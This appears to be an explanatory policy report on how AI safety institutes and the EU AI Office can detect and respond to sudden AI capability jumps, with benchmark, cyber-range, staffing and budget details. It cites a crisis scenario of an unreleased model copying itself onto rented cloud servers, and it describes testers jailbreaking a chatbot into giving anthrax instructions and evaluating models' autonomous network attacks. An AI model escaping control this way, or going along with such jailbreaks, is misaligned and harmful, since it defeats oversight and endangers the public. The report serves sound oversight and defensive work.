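# How national AI safety institutes and the EU AI Act can respond quickly to sudden changes in AI capabilities

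## What counts as a sudden change in AI capabilities, and what does a quick response involve?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and advise on their risks, usually without power to give orders. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. The institutes and the AI Office both have to cope with capability jumps, which are large rises in AI models' abilities that happen in less time than oversight bodies need to notice them and act.

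AI safety institutes have worried about sudden advances in AI since they were founded. By mid-2024, the US, the UK, Japan, Canada and Singapore had each set one up. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy website, quotes the UK institute's mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". That institute is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its US counterpart, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, began as the US AI Safety Institute, later became CAISI and is now called CAISSI. The essay also notes that the EU's AI Office has powers beyond those of a technical centre, since it can request information from the companies behind the models and apply sanctions.

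### Models, providers and tests

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. Training produces its weights, the large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Under the AI Act, the company that develops a model and places it on the market is its "provider". Many providers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. With an open-weights model, anyone can download, run and change the weights, and the provider cannot recall the copies.

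Safeguards are measures a provider puts around a model to prevent harmful use, such as filters that block certain requests. They can make one model look like two. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

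An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Pre-deployment testing means testing by outsiders before public release. Fable 5.2 went through it in the autumn of 2026, and the outside testers included UK AISI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Testers who get only the safeguarded version learn what the public can do with the model today, but may miss what it could do if the safeguards failed.

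### The response chain

A response to a capability jump has five steps: detect, assess, decide, act and review. First, someone with access to the model, or to reports of its behaviour, has to notice that something has changed. Testers then have to establish how large the change is and what harm it makes possible. Next, an authorised official has to choose a measure, usually on incomplete evidence. Carrying it out requires either a legal power or the provider's cooperation. Finally, the responsible body has to check whether the measure worked and then tighten, loosen or drop it.

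The steps mostly happen one after another, so their times add up. An institute that cuts its testing from six weeks to one gains little if the decision then takes six months.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. To respond, a government would need to know who would detect this, which agency would be responsible, whom to consult, and what legal powers could stop it, such as an order to shut the machines down. In a pilot study, the researchers rated how far governments could use such capabilities across a range of crisis scenarios. In the vast majority of cases, a government could use the capability in time only if it had prepared beforehand. Some scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system called for 12 of the 13 capabilities rated,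 with no substitute for any of them, so lacking even one would make the response fail. This evidence is thin, because the researchers assigned the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and they say the results are tentative. The need for preparation is plausible even without the ratings, because it is hard to draft a legal power in the middle of an emergency.

Much of the present system is reactive oversight, in which an event, test result or threshold triggers duties or powers. AI companies' "if-then commitments" work the same way. The company commits to applying a stated precaution if evaluations show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous capability. Mengesha and colleagues explain that this lets the parties settle in advance who acts and how, without having to forecast when the capability will appear. But the parties can disagree over where a threshold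 lies or whether a model has crossed it. Published thresholds differ substantially between developers, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator thezvi noted that each new Anthropic model scores moderately higher than the last on the company's biology tests, and asked what number would have triggered the next threshold. He expected some future model to bring a step change and was not convinced that the tests would catch it in advance.

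### Sudden on one measure, steady on another

Whether a change looks sudden depends heavily on the measure. Two widely used ones gave opposite impressions of the same months in 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and goals by playing. Models score higher the fewer actions they need compared with people. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. ARC Prize called this a "noticeable step-function change".

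The other measure is the index described in *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces it, found one change of pace, in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In a later analysis, it fitted a straight line that rises 14 points a year from September 2024. That line, fitted before Astra had a score, gave a forecast of 165.3 for the first week of September 2026. Astra, the model behind the leap on ARC-AGI-3, scored within a point of that forecast, at 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

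Part of the explanation lies in how ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into points. For each level of a game that a model completes, the score is

$$\left(\frac{\text{actions a strong human tester needed}}{\text{actions the model needed}}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above the human result. A model that needs five times as many actions as the human gets 4% for the level, one that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that needs a quarter more gets 64%. The squaring holds inefficient models near zero and then lifts them quickly. Test runs also stop at five times the median human action count, so a slower model gets nothing at all for that level.

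The scoring rule does not explain everything. ARC Prize had expected models to solve games clumsily at first and become efficient later. Instead, it saw a pattern closer to on-off. Once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

Tasks with many steps produce the same effect without any special scoring. Suppose a model must complete all 32 steps of a task, as in the UK institute's cyber tests, where it must carry a simulated attack through to the end. If the steps are independent and the model succeeds at each with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^{32}$.

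| Success at each step | Success at the whole 32-step task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

From the first row to the last, reliability per step rises by eight percentage points, and a task that almost always failed now succeeds more often than not. It is correct to describe this as steady progress on single steps and also as a jump in the number of completed tasks.

This calculation is simplified. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model that fails at one may well fail at similar ones. A model can also notice a mistake and try again, which raises its success rate on the whole task. A single very hard step can hold the completion rate at zero until some model masters it, and the rate then rises more steeply than in the table. Even so, testers can get earlier warning by tracking success on single steps, while using completion of the whole task to measure the danger,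 since the completed task is what causes the damage.

A smooth general index can also hide unevenness between fields. Lee gives Astra a record 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index, but 164 on the software engineering version, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A high index score also doesn't establish what a model can do in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

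Some apparent jumps come from comparing scores from different test setups. A harness is the software that gives a model its task during a test and determines what the model can remember. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats all providers' models alike, and 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and admits that the news site's own coverage had made the same comparison. An oversight body that makes this mistake at the detection step will begin its assessment with a wrong estimate of the jump's size.

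### How far behind a slow response falls

The same progress can count as a jump for a body that responds slowly but not for one that responds quickly. At the index's steady rate of 14 points a year, the best models gain about 7 points during a six-month response. That is roughly the gap in Epoch AI's table between GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025 (155.1), and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 (162.5). During a six-week response they gain less than 2 points, which is smaller than the margin of error on a single model's score.

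AI progress may itself speed up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if AI systems took over all of AI research. Its central estimate is that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of that point. A response that took six months would then span about five years of progress at today's rate. The estimate assumes that no other bottleneck appears, and the paper calls the evidence mixed on whether computing power for experiments would be one. It concludes that governments must prepare in advance and activate those preparations as evidence comes in.

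### Where jumps come from

A capability jump can come from a larger training run, better training or tools for an existing model, or the discovery of an ability the model already had.

A larger training run produces a new model, so this kind of jump happens before release. A threshold on training computation, such as the AI Act's, can catch it. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more, which leaves some time to prepare. But companies use new systems internally before releasing them, and outsiders may see nothing of it, so a body that waits for the release to begin its response starts late. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. As thezvi points out, that figure referred to an internal model, not to Mythos 5.2, which the company was releasing.

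Providers can improve an existing model's abilities, before or after release, by training it further, even several times, or by changing the tools around it while leaving its weights alone. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published 20 days after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, describes a case of the second kind. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game grew too long. OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the higher number, and ARC Prize does not count results on the public games, which are easier, but both runs used the same weights. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex already used both settings,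 so its customers had a stronger system than the one the official test was measuring.

That brings the case close to the third origin, where the model does not change but people discover what it can do. The clearest example is in *ARC-AGI-3*, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built by hand. The harness supplied a strategy, which explains some of the gain, but the model had been able to carry out that strategy all along. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the same harness. A low score alone therefore does not show whether the model lacks an ability or testers have not yet found how to bring it out.

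Discoveries of this kind can come at any time after release, from anyone with access. Pre-deployment testing shows what a model can do with the tools and ideas the testers had at the time, so the results can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, it can respond to a late discovery by tightening safeguards or withdrawing access. If the weights are open, it can do neither, and the act step must target something other than the model.

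## Which bodies oversee advanced AI, and what mandates, staff and money do they have?

The UK institute and its US counterpart can detect and assess a jump in capabilities, but they cannot order a provider to do anything. Other parts of government have to decide how to respond, and the provider usually has to agree. The EU's AI Office both tests models and enforces the law on them, with fewer specialists than the UK institute has.

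### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its website describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its staff test models, research safeguards and inform policymakers. No act of parliament gives it powers over companies, and providers voluntarily let it test their models. The UK still had no counterpart to the EU AI Act in the autumn of 2025, when the AI news publication Transformer compared the UK and EU systems in *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

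The institute's founding aim, to "minimise surprise", suits the detect and assess steps. A regulator usually needs a legal ground to examine a company's product, but the institute's staff can start as soon as a provider grants access. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. When its staff get past a model's safeguards, they tell the company, which tries to fix the weakness. If a company refused to fix it, the institute could publish its findings or warn ministers, but it could not block the model's release.

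Published headcounts for the institute differ. Transformer put its staff at about 250 in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The institute now claims over 100 technical staff on its website. The New York Times puts the whole staff at roughly 100, but that is probably the number of technical staff alone.

The institute is also the best-funded agency of its kind, with £240 million from the government in 2025 and about £66 million to spend each year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same budget included £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) go rogue, so its mandate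 includes the act step, which the institute's does not.

### The US centre at the Commerce Department

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute under Biden. In 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Its current name uses "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

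Under the mandate set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main government contact for model testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, helps to write voluntary standards, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also assesses foreign models and represents the US abroad in opposing regulation that the administration considers burdensome. The mandate gives it no power to compel providers.

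The evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This lets a small staff concentrate on known dangers, but gives them less reason to look for dangers not yet demonstrated, which a sudden jump in capabilities may well bring.

Other agencies handle classified testing of cyber capabilities. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that gave this work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. These agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A warning from classified testing may therefore reach outside researchers late or not at all.

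After press reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its test results, Senator Budd wrote to ask the administration to let publication continue as far as possible. By November the centre had stopped publishing research and had no permanent director, according to AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). But NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the first press report, so the halt either came later than reported or did not cover every model.

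AP calls the centre "tiny" without giving a headcount. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's, and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it stayed the same for three consecutive fiscal years. A bill before Congress, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum in committee but withdrew the amendment because he could not yet know exactly what the centre would require. The House Science Committee's version (2026) would give the commerce secretary 60 days after enactment to set up the centre, under another new name. Until such a law passes, a secretary can reshape the centre without asking Congress, as happened in 2025.

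### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency, because the AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order measures and fine providers.

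Besides enforcement, the office works on standards and guidance, the drafting of the Code of Practice, and research on AI safety, according to the OECD's database of AI policies. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act also made it responsible for supervising AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

An office that is both regulator and technical body can save time, because the people who assess a model work with those who prepare the legal response and don't have to persuade a separate agency that a finding matters. But the same specialists may have to test models, answer providers' questions and collect evidence that will hold up in court. Providers may also speak less freely to an office that can fine them than to an institute that cannot.

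The office was slow to reach its planned size. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it started work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). More than a year later it had just over 125. A Commission official put the total at around 145 in August 2026, according to *EU blir världens AI-polis* from the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

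Only some of them supervise the most capable models. This is the job of the office's AI safety unit, which had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Croatian news site tportal, citing Politico, gives 37 in *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The difference may depend on who counts as a member of the unit. A separate unit handles regulation and compliance, and the two together employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

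| Body | What the figure covers | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | All staff | about 250 | August 2025 | Transformer |
| UK AISI | Technical staff | about 90 | August 2025 | Transformer |
| UK AISI | Technical staff | over 100 | 2026 | AI Security Institute |
| UK AISI | Annual budget | about £66 million | 2026 | Mint |
| UK AISI | Additional funding | £120 million | October 2026 | AFP |
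| CAISSI | Annual budget | $10 million | November 2026 | AP |
| AI Office | All staff | about 145 | August 2026 | Dagens PS |
| AI Office | Safety unit | 36 | July 2026 | Stan |
| AI Office | Safety unit | over 40 | 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
| AI Office | Safety and compliance units | 71 | July 2026 | Politis |
| AI Office | Budget | €46.5 million | 2025 | Transformer |

### What has changed since the first institutes

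Renan Araujo and colleagues identify a "first wave" of institutes in the UK, the US and Japan in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. All three were technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their work centred on safety evaluations, supported by research, standards and cooperation between governments and industry.

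The study also reports criticism that the institutes specialised too narrowly, duplicated the work of existing standards bodies and were too close to industry. Closeness to industry directly affects how quickly an institute can respond. An institute without powers gets early access to models by staying on good terms with the companies, but this may also make it reluctant to publish an unwelcome finding.

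Two years later, the UK and US institutes still have no regulatory powers, but their purposes have changed. The UK institute has replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the US institute now combines testing with promoting American industry. The EU's AI Office, which the study had compared with the first wave of institutes, has changed more because it gained enforcement powers.

### Institutes in other countries

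Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-backed body. The institute develops voluntary procedures and guidance for companies, and IAPS describes this work on standards as light-touch.

South Korea followed in November 2024 and placed its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. The country's general AI law took effect in January 2026. The science ministry enforces it, so testing and enforcement remain separate.

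Singapore's government gave the role of national AI safety institute to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, so it did not have to spend time building a new organisation. The centre researches and tests AI but does not regulate it.

In 2024, Canada committed C$50 million over five years to its AI safety institute. The institute is part of the federal industry department and works partly through outside researchers. Like the others, it needs companies' cooperation to access unreleased models.

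France created its institute, INESIA, in early 2025 as a partnership of existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computing research institute Inria. It can call on specialists those bodies already employ, but must coordinate several organisations to do so. It has no enforcement role over general-purpose AI models because the AI Act reserves that role for the Commission.

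India chose a similar design for its institute in January 2025, with a central hub and a network of universities and other research partners. The institute is part of the government's IndiaAI programme. Much of its planned work concerns India's languages and social conditions, which tests designed elsewhere may not cover.

In November 2025, Australia announced an institute within its federal industry department and planned to open it in early 2026. The government assigned it to test models and advise existing industry regulators. The New York Times lists it among the institutes that now exist, along with one in China.

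### Why hiring limits speed

Oversight bodies have to respond to a sudden jump in AI capabilities with the staff they already have, because hiring takes too long. Recruitment at the AI Office takes several months, according to Transformer, so a new employee may well start after the model that prompted the vacancy has been replaced by a newer one.

Pay is one reason for the shortage. Transformer found that AI Office salaries range from $55,000 to $120,000 and are lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Ten $1 million salaries would use up CAISSI's annual budget, leaving nothing for computing power. EU pay scales are rigid, whereas the UK institute can pay more than the civil service normally does.

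The US has tried to shorten its hiring procedures instead. NIST advertised a job, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip parts of the usual competition, and justified this by a "severe shortage of candidates". Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told Congress that he wants experts to come for limited "tours of duty". They would bring recent experience of AI companies' methods but would soon leave.

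The AI Office can also hire only EU citizens, and the Commission faces political pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that there are very few European AI specialists, and that many of them prefer the US or cities other than Brussels. Some candidates also take other jobs while they wait for an answer. The UK institute can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, and at least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025.

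The AI Office took more than a year to fill two senior posts. Its safety unit had no permanent head from its creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025) of the regulatory news service MLex reported the appointment of Matthieu Delescluse. According to tportal, he is a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty a year later. By July 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor.

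The UK and US institutes started much faster. The Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations notes in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that within three months the UK institute hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. The US institute recruited the prominent researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety about as quickly. But in April 2026 the administration hired a director for the US institute and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months.

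Security clearance can add a further delay. Tests of whether a model could help build a weapon or attack a network may draw on classified information, and background checks for access to it commonly take months. The UK institute recruits some staff from the intelligence agencies, and these recruits are likely to have clearance already. Its freedom to hire foreigners helps less here, because they often find it harder to get clearance.

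Computing power and access to models determine how much an institute's staff can do. The New York Times watched four UK specialists use an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot until it gave instructions for making anthrax. Four people could not have done that by hand, and with enough computing power a team can run several such tests at once. The UK institute advertises substantial computing resources and priority access to leading models.

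Outside contractors can help a small office through a busy period. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of its Scientific Panel, to evaluate a model. But Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, considers people qualified to assess the most advanced models even scarcer than the office's own staff. Contractors also save little time unless the office has agreed contracts, confidentiality terms and secure access with them in advance.

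### How many people does the AI Office need?

The European think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose AI models. According to Christoph, it argues that the Commission's projected staff and budget are inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Christoph adds that the Commission team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had more people than the AI Office and years of practice in competition cases.

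Other estimates fall in the same range. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called in December 2024 for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone, and Dagens PS estimates that over 150 are likely needed. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, eight think tanks asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030 in an open letter in September 2026. The letter repeats Pour Demain's number and date, so it endorses that estimate but does not independently confirm it.

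How far the office falls short depends on which staff are counted. A staff of 160 would be four times the safety unit's roughly 40 people. The safety and compliance units together already have 71, and Politis reports that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to them during 2027, for a total of about 111. These are probably the same posts as the 38 additional people in AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). If so, most of the new staff will arrive well after the enforcement powers took effect.

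To grow from 71 to 160 people by the end of 2030, the two units would need to add about 20 a year. The entire AI Office grew by roughly that number between the autumn of 2025 and August 2026, although it had planned to grow faster. In the autumn of 2025 it intended to recruit 35 people by the end of the year, and in November it wanted 53 more for its additional duties, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The target therefore looks attainable only if the Commission gives these units almost all of the Office's new posts or hires considerably faster.

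Not every new recruit would work on capability jumps. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should cover the full range of risks, including those that get less press coverage, rather than spend all its supervisory resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. A quick response depends more on the number of technical specialists available at short notice than on total staff, and Pour Demain's figure of 160 does not show how many such specialists there would be.

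### The international network

Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its technical work more closely. Christoph says its members are developing shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation standards.

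The members have also run joint tests. In the first, specialists from the UK, the US and Singapore tested the same Meta model to see how much differences in method changed the results. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. Joint testing can save time in a crisis, because an institute that trusts another's method can act on the result without repeating the whole test. It also makes institutes less likely to mistake a change in the testing setup for a jump in capabilities.

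The network has no publicly known procedure for urgent warnings, such as a duty to notify other members within a set time. The UK institute says it shares findings with allies, so it can still warn them directly. Whether a warning reaches the AI Office quickly depends on whether the institute is willing to share it and on the confidentiality terms under which the provider gave access to the model.

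## How quickly can a safety institute measure a new capability?

UK AISI can test a new model and publish the results within about three weeks if it already has a suitable test, but it needs months if it first has to build a harder one. On 1 December 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models had solved a test the first time it was used, and that the test had taken five months to build. The test measured how well models carry out cyber-attacks, a field in which the institute published results and methods several times that year.

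### From access to publication

An evaluation can start only when the provider grants access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that two US companies withheld access to some models in September 2026. The institute released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, The New York Times reports. The evaluation may have taken longer than six days, because the institute could have received the model before the announcement.

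Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published its warning on 1 December, 18 days after the last test. OpenAI had released a safeguarded version in mid-November, so customers had been using it for about two weeks when the warning came out.

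*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of cyber test that the AI Security Institute used. The shorter kind is the capture-the-flag task, in which a model must find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. By July the suite had 70 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder. The institute averaged its results over five runs, allowing up to 2.5 million tokens per run on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so the token budget limits how long it can keep trying.

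Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert level, where every model had failed before April 2025. The institute's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Digital Today dates to 30 April, gave 71.4% for that model and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The Decoder notes that the gap between the two models is within the margin of error. The figure for Mythos Preview also changed by more than four points within weeks, so small differences on this suite are weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

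The second kind of test is the cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. The institute's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

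The average conceals a split. Three finished attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, so its seven failed attempts reached about

$$\frac{10 \times 22 - 3 \times 32}{7} \approx 18$$

steps each. That is only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually got. The improvement thus came largely from attempts that got past some obstacle in the middle and then went all the way to the end.

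Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the attempts are independent, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. More attempts would narrow the range but require more computing power and, unless the institute can run them in parallel, more time.

The tests also did not establish the upper limit of the model's ability. Mythos Preview was still making progress when its tokens ran out, and the institute expected it to do better with a larger budget. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The results may also overstate the model's ability, because neither range had active defenders or penalised it for setting off alarms. The institute concluded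 that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had a way in, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the AI Security Institute published on 13 May, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones could be luck, because two equally able models would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. But these were also the first completions of Cooling Tower, which makes a real improvement more likely. An institute that tests a model only once, when it is announced, can therefore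 have an outdated estimate a month later.

Testing a model's safeguards is separate from measuring its capabilities, and it is getting slower. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the time the institute's specialists needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The New York Times reports that they needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in 2026. Several hours is still short compared with the rest of an evaluation. To measure what a model can do, the institute can save that time by testing a version with the safeguards switched off.

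### Where the doubling times come from

The institute summarises progress in cyber skills as a doubling time. It first assigns each task in its narrow suite of short, self-contained tasks a length, which is the time a human expert would take. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates across the suite to calculate the model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

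Finally, the institute fits a curve through the time horizons of the best models at each date:

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Here $H_0$ is the time horizon at the start, $t$ the number of months since then, and $d$ the doubling time. In November 2025 the institute estimated $d$ at 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The later estimate rests on few models, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. The institute calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's data on software tasks.

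Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend predicted. The institute could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its suite had become too easy. When a model solves nearly every task, the institute can tell that its time horizon is long but not how long. The longest task in the suite takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt, and the sixth in every attempt once the institute lifted the token limit.

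In this analysis, the institute limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. But recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so the limit probably hides more of their ability. A later post in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve. The doubling time of 4.7 months therefore applies to one test suite at one token limit, and officials should not assume that it describes AI progress in general.

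### Zero Energy

After April, the institute built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the US security firm SpecterOps and gave it much stronger protection than The Last Ones, including automated defences on individual machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

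The designers of earlier ranges planted a weakness for the model to find. They planted none in Zero Energy, and the NCSC found no complete route to the target when it reviewed the design, Diario TI reports. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

Two did. The time and cost figures are medians.

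| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Time per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in many headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve are much stronger evidence than three out of ten, and imply a true success rate of about 74% or higher, again assuming the runs are independent.

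The Decoder reports that in July GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result of any model on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. But it never succeeded on Zero Energy, where the next generation always did. The Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on any of its earlier ranges.

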